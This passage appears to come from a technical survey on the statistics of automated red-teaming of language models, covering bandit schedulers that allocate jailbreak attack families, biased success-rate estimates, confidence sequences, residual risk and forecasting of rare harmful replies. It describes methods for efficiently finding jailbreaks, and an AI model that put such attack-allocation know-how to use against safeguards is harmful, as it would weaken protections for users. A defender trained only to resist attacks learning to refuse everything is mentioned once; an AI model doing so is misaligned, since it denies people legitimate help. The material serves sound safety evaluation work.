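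One new defense can also affect many families at once. Anthropic reports that the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If every family's rate fell in the same proportion, A's 80% would become about 4.1% and B's 30% about 1.5%. A would still be the better arm, but a tester would need about 650 attacks per family, up from about 15, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The scheduler may therefore have to start learning again, with many more attacks needed to tell the families apart.

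Developers increasingly run attack and defense as a cycle. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company uses an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, to find weaknesses in its browser agent and patch them before anyone abuses them. Wallace and colleagues report that by July 2026, OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2. GPT-Red itself could still find working attacks on every model up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then used it to train GPT-5.6.

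Old success rates are a doubtful guide to the next version of a model. An attack that worked often is a good candidate for that version's training data, so its high success rate may be why it later stops working.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trained an attacker and a defender in turns, freezing one while the other learned. They gave the attacker a head start so the defender wouldn't dominate. They also mixed harmless requests into the defender's training, because a defender rewarded only for resisting attacks could learn to refuse everything. The attacks became much less varied during training, and two recent remedies didn't help.

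A scheduler can handle training in turns more easily than a defender that reacts after every attack, because the target stays fixed during each of the attacker's turns and the developer knows when the turn ends. Restarting the scheduler at the start of each of these turns, with less weight on its earlier results, would suit this well, although the attacker's own improvement would still change the arms' rewards within a turn.

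### No trial on successive versions

Nobody appears to have tested a bandit designed for changing rewards against successive versions of a language model. Shukla and colleagues note that estimates can become stale and that an attacker can keep updating them as the target changes, but they tested only fixed models. Ziakas and colleagues expect Red-Bandit's scheduler to settle on the best attack styles when the budget is large, which also assumes the target stays the same for long enough. *JailMeter* tests models of different ages but uses no scheduler.

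In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could take several versions of one model in order of release and switch from one to the next during a run. They could compare a scheduler that is given the switch times with three that aren't: ordinary Thompson sampling, a sliding-window method and a change-detection method. Some runs should have no switch, to measure how much each method loses by discarding earlier results. The attacks and the judge would have to stay the same throughout, unlike in the RedTWIZ tournaments.

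## What a scheduled test campaign can say about a model's safety

A red-teaming campaign can show that a model fails or estimate how often it fails. A scheduler helps find failures but makes their frequency harder to estimate, because it favors attack strategies that have worked before. One harmful reply proves that a failure exists regardless of how the tester found the prompt, but an estimate of frequency depends on how the tester chose the prompts.

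In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) object to ranking models or attacks by attack success rates that don't measure comparable things. They consider a comparison sound if the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and both measurements are valid. They don't object to red-teaming that only collects examples of failures.

### The same scheduler on two models

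The overall success rate of a campaign is the average of the attack families' success rates, weighted by how many attacks each family received. A scheduler sets those weights according to how the model responds, so they can differ between two models tested with the same families.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates of the three families | 60%, 10%, 10% | 40%, 40%, 40% |
| Overall rate with equal allocation | 27% | 40% |
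| Overall rate with 90% of attacks from the best family and 5% from each other family | 55% | 40% |

A model looks safer when attempts are divided equally among attack strategies than when a scheduler allocates them. Both results are correct, but the first describes the model's safety against an average attack, and the second describes its safety against an attacker who learns what works. In simulations by Horal and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 failed 49 percentage points less often than Llama 3.1 8B under round robin, but only 13.5 points less often under Thompson sampling.

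Using the same scheduler on both models doesn't fix this, because the weights will still differ. A tester could instead define the measure as the success rate this scheduler reaches in 200 attacks, starting with no information. Two models can be fairly compared on that measure, but early luck affects the allocation, so the comparison requires several complete campaigns per model. Most trials of schedulers on language models report only one.

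The number of attempts per request matters just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and a rival 31% on the same model. The first method drew 392 replies to each request and picked the most promising for judging, while the rival drew only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. When the same team sent each plain request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, at a setting that makes replies very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

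Some requests in these tests are also harmless. In one published set, Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with only one of ten requests about political activities would clearly violate the provider's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A scheduler that also chooses the category of harm would make this problem worse, since it would learn to prefer categories where the model complies because the requests give it no reason to refuse.

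### Why the recorded averages are biased

Reporting each family separately avoids the problem of weighting them, but the per-family success rates are biased too. Suppose a greedy scheduler gives every family five attacks, permanently drops any family that fails all five, and gives each of the others 95 more. A family whose attacks succeed 20% of the time has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of being dropped. If it is dropped, its recorded success rate is 0%, although the exact one-sided 95% upper bound after no successes in five attempts is about 45%.

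If the family survives, its recorded rate averages 20.5%. Over both outcomes, the average is 13.8%, well below the true 20%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) explains why good and bad luck don't cancel out. After a lucky start, a family gets many more attacks, which pull its average back towards the true rate, but after an unlucky start it gets few or none, so its average stays low. The paper also proves that the bias is never positive for greedy, epsilon-greedy, UCB-type and Thompson sampling schedulers when the tester fixes the family and the length of the campaign in advance.

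Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula for the bias of a given arm:

bias = −Cov(recorded average, number of pulls) / (expected number of pulls)

The covariance is positive when an arm with a better record gets more pulls, so the bias is negative. In simulations by Nie and colleagues with a UCB-type scheduler, the bias of the best arm soon disappeared, but inferior arms could stay underestimated for a long time. A red-teaming report would therefore tend to overstate a model's safety against families that the scheduler rarely used. Families that it never used, such as some in the RedTWIZ simulations, have no average.

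Shin and colleagues also show that other testing habits inflate recorded success rates. If a tester stops using an attack family at its first success, a family with a true rate of 20% will have a recorded rate of 40% on average. Picking out the best family afterwards also inflates its rate. If seven families all succeed 20% of the time and each gets 30 attacks, the highest recorded rate will average about 30%. The headline rate in a report may therefore be too high, while the rates for neglected families are too low.

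### Repairing the averages

The simplest fix is to set a minimum number of attacks for every family in advance. To be 95% confident that a family's success rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 failures in a row. With a minimum of 59 instead of five, the family in the example would have only about a two-in-a-million chance of failing every time. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row, or 2,990 attacks for ten families. The estimate should use only this fixed batch, because adding the attacks that the scheduler chose later brings back some of the bias.

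A tester who cares more about the overall rate can set aside a sample of attacks and choose the family and request for each at random, regardless of earlier results. If the sample contains 200 of 1,000 attacks and the true average is 30%, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points. Two models tested this way would have to differ by about 13 points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The sample will find fewer failures than 200 scheduled attacks would, but the scheduler can still learn from its results.

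Shukla and colleagues tested the learned choice of attacks on separate requests, which gives a fair estimate of how well it works on new ones. This test doesn't measure the success rates of the 70 attacks, and the learned choice differs from model to model.

#### Weighting by selection probability

Inverse-probability weighting can recover a family's success rate from the scheduled attacks themselves. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) gives the estimate for arm a over T pulls as

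(1/T) · Σ (reward at pull t) / e_t(a), summed over the pulls of a

where e_t(a) is the probability with which the scheduler was going to pick a at that point. This is the correction that EXP3 makes internally.

The weights remove the bias but can make the estimate very noisy. The table shows this for a family with a true success rate of 20% in a campaign of 1,000 attacks.

| Selection probability at every pull | Expected attacks from the family | Standard error |
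|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 100 | 4.4 points |
| 1% | 10 | 14 points |

At a selection probability of 1%, which epsilon-greedy gives each unfavored arm when ε = 0.1 and there are ten arms, a single extra success raises the estimate by 10 points. As the probability approaches zero, extreme estimates become more common and the usual confidence intervals stop being reliable. *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) gives intervals that stay valid even when selection probabilities shrink towards zero. It gives later data less weight the more strongly the algorithm exploits what it has learned. But it estimates how much a learned policy improves on a fixed one, and a safety report usually needs the success rate of each attack family.

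Weighting also requires a scheduler that makes random choices and a record of each family's selection probabilities during the campaign. Standard UCB is deterministic, so each probability is either 0 or 1, and no weight can make up for attacks that had no chance of being sent. With good estimates for every family, a tester can work out what results equal allocation would have given and compare models X and Y on that basis.

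#### Intervals that allow for stopping at any time

Testers also like to check results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. A standard 95% confidence interval doesn't account for these repeated checks. If a tester computes the interval at ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one of the ten misses the true rate is about 19%.

Confidence sequences are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them in terms of betting against a hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, however long the betting continues. A 95% confidence sequence contains every success rate against which the bettor has not yet reached 20 times the stake.

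A confidence sequence gives a wider interval than a method that fixes the sample size in advance. After 20 successes in 100 attacks, a sequence built by betting, with the stake spread evenly over all possible rates, gives an interval of 9% to 35%, compared with 13% to 29% for an exact fixed-sample interval. Matching the narrower width would take well over twice as many attacks. The coverage guarantee also holds when a scheduler uses the results to decide when to stop using a family, provided that the family's success rate stays constant. The recorded average is still biased, however. A tester who wants the intervals for seven families to hold simultaneously needs a 99.3% sequence for each.

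*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies such a sequence to a language model's rate of violations. Sampling stops as soon as the whole interval lies above or below the permitted rate. A red team could use the same rule to decide whether a family's success rate is under a limit set before the campaign.

### Residual risk in fuzzing

Fuzzers often run for days without finding a bug, so researchers have studied what they can conclude from finding none. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) treats a fuzzing campaign like an ecologist's survey. Each input is a sample, and the code blocks, paths or bugs it reveals are species. The missing mass, which Good-UCB estimates for each attack family, measures how much the campaign has left to find.

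Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define residual risk as the probability that the next input triggers a bug when the campaign has found none. They bound it in two steps:

residual risk ≤ chance that the next input reveals anything new ≤ expected number of new things it reveals

The Good–Turing formula estimates the chance that the next input reaches something new from the number of blocks seen exactly once. This estimate can be much too high, because one input may reach hundreds of new blocks at once. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one block seen only once. In one 24-hour run on Freetype2, a font library, 425 blocks had appeared exactly once, but only 59 inputs had reached them. When the fuzzer ran the same number of inputs again, 58 of them reached something new. Across eight programs, the median error of the new estimate was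 a fifth of Good–Turing's, and a tester who used it to decide when to stop would have wasted about a seventh as much time as one who used Good–Turing.

Under this stopping rule, the tester picks a threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, and stops when the estimated risk falls below it. The rule is sound if the inputs are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change, as in fuzzing without coverage feedback. Even then, the threshold applies to a single input, so at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per input, another 10,000 inputs would have a 63% chance of triggering a bug.

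Coverage-guided fuzzers break the assumption because each new seed makes some undiscovered bugs easier to reach. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators made for unguided fuzzing substantially understate the risk, and that an engineer who relied on them might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended risk level. One of their remedies uses only the data collected since the fuzzer last added a seed, but Lee and Böhme report that this remedy still sometimes underestimates the risk.

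Estimates of the total amount of code a fuzzer could reach are less well supported. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) note that nobody knows the true total for most large programs, so they propose to test the estimators on generated programs where it is known. They also plan to check whether the estimates stay the same, as they should, when inputs are grouped into 60-minute instead of 15-minute periods.

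*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test of a proposed stopping point, reached when the number of blocks seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The hypothesis is that coverage feedback has little effect after that point. The report preregisters the experiment and has no results yet.

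### Residual risk with an adaptive attacker

A fuzzer that has found no bugs still has coverage data from which to estimate the chance of finding something new. If a language model has refused every attack, the red team has only the refusals. After 299 of them, it can be 95% confident that the attack success rate is below 1%, provided that all 299 attacks were independent draws from the same generator.

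An attacker that learns doesn't produce such draws. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2% chance of revealing a trick that makes later attempts succeed 20% of the time, and nothing works until then. The attacker is quite likely to get 299 refusals before it finds the trick. A constant success rate of at most 1% would give at most about 10 successes on average in the next 1,000 attempts, but an attacker that still has to find the trick would average about 110 over the same number.

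The tester can avoid this by freezing the attacker, erasing its memory between attempts and sampling from it at fixed settings. The bound then applies to the frozen attacker, but not to the same attacker after it has learned more. Using only recent data in fuzzing is a similar remedy with the same drawback: the tester must restart the count after every update to the attacker.

Freezing the attacker can't help with attack families that nobody included. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) note in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it can't reach. Similarly, a scheduler can't find failures that only a missing family would reveal. The *AutoRISE* run on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, for example, started with nine techniques, and the coding agent then invented two far more effective ones. Even a very precise success rate for the original nine would have given no information about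 those two. A residual-risk estimate should therefore always list the attacks it covers.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A failure that never appears in a thousand tests can still occur every day in a service that answers millions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from prompts that have not yet failed. A prompt that always seems to get a refusal may have a small chance of getting a harmful reply, and they call this chance p its elicitation probability. They convert it to a score

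ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and find that the highest scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the size of the deployment.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred typically has p = 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest in a thousand has p = 1 in 10,000. The line then predicts about 1 in 460 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000, so the tester would have forecast a serious weakness without seeing a harmful reply.

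Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the value for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst prompt, the share was 72%. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

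They also used the forecasts to allocate a red-teaming budget between a strong attacker model and a weaker one that was 10 to 100 times cheaper. Following the forecasts led to the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Unlike UCB or Thompson sampling, this method chooses the arm likely to reach the worst failure with the whole budget, so it suits a tester looking for severe failures.

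The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Adversaries who adapt would break this assumption, and Jones and colleagues didn't study them. A scheduler's choices would also break it, so a tester should fit the line to a separate random sample. The largest forecasts in the study covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, far short of the billions that a popular service receives.

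The method also requires very small probabilities as input, which take many samples to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate them by sampling from a version of the model whose internal activity they have altered to make harmful replies more likely. They weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This is the same kind of correction as inverse-probability weighting, applied to replies instead of attack families. Their approach matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it needs access to the model's weights.

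Their results also show how much a ranking can depend on the number of samples. When the team took only the most likely output, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 plain requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Judge errors could account for part of the increase, since even a very accurate judge may wrongly flag one or two of 10,000 replies.

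Angell and colleagues also had another model rephrase the requests without trying to disguise them, and some of the harm probabilities changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's harm probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the request in general.

### What a report should disclose

Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They recommend stating exactly what the rate is meant to measure, checking that the requests are harmful, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. A report on a scheduled campaign needs further details, because the scheduler's allocation of attempts is part of the result.

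| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Arms | The attack families and harmful requests, how each family produces its prompts, and any families added, dropped or never tried |
| Budget | Calls to the target, including those for exploration, attempts per request, turns per conversation, and number of repeated campaigns |
| Allocation | The scheduler and its settings, any earlier results it started from, attacks and successes per family, and the size of any minimum or random sample |
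| Judge | The definition of a harmful reply, the judge's version, its error rates by family and target, and how people checked its verdicts |
| Model version | The exact version and dates of testing, system prompt, sampling settings and filters, and any change during the campaign |
| Stopping rule | What ended the campaign and each series of attempts, and whether the tester fixed the rule in advance |

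Testers have to plan their logging before the first attack, since Chouldechova and colleagues warn that many of these problems can't be corrected afterwards without very detailed records. For each attack, the log should contain at least the family, the request, the selection probability, the model version, the full reply and the judge's verdict. Others can then recalculate the results with a different judge or a different weighting of the families, without rerunning the campaign.
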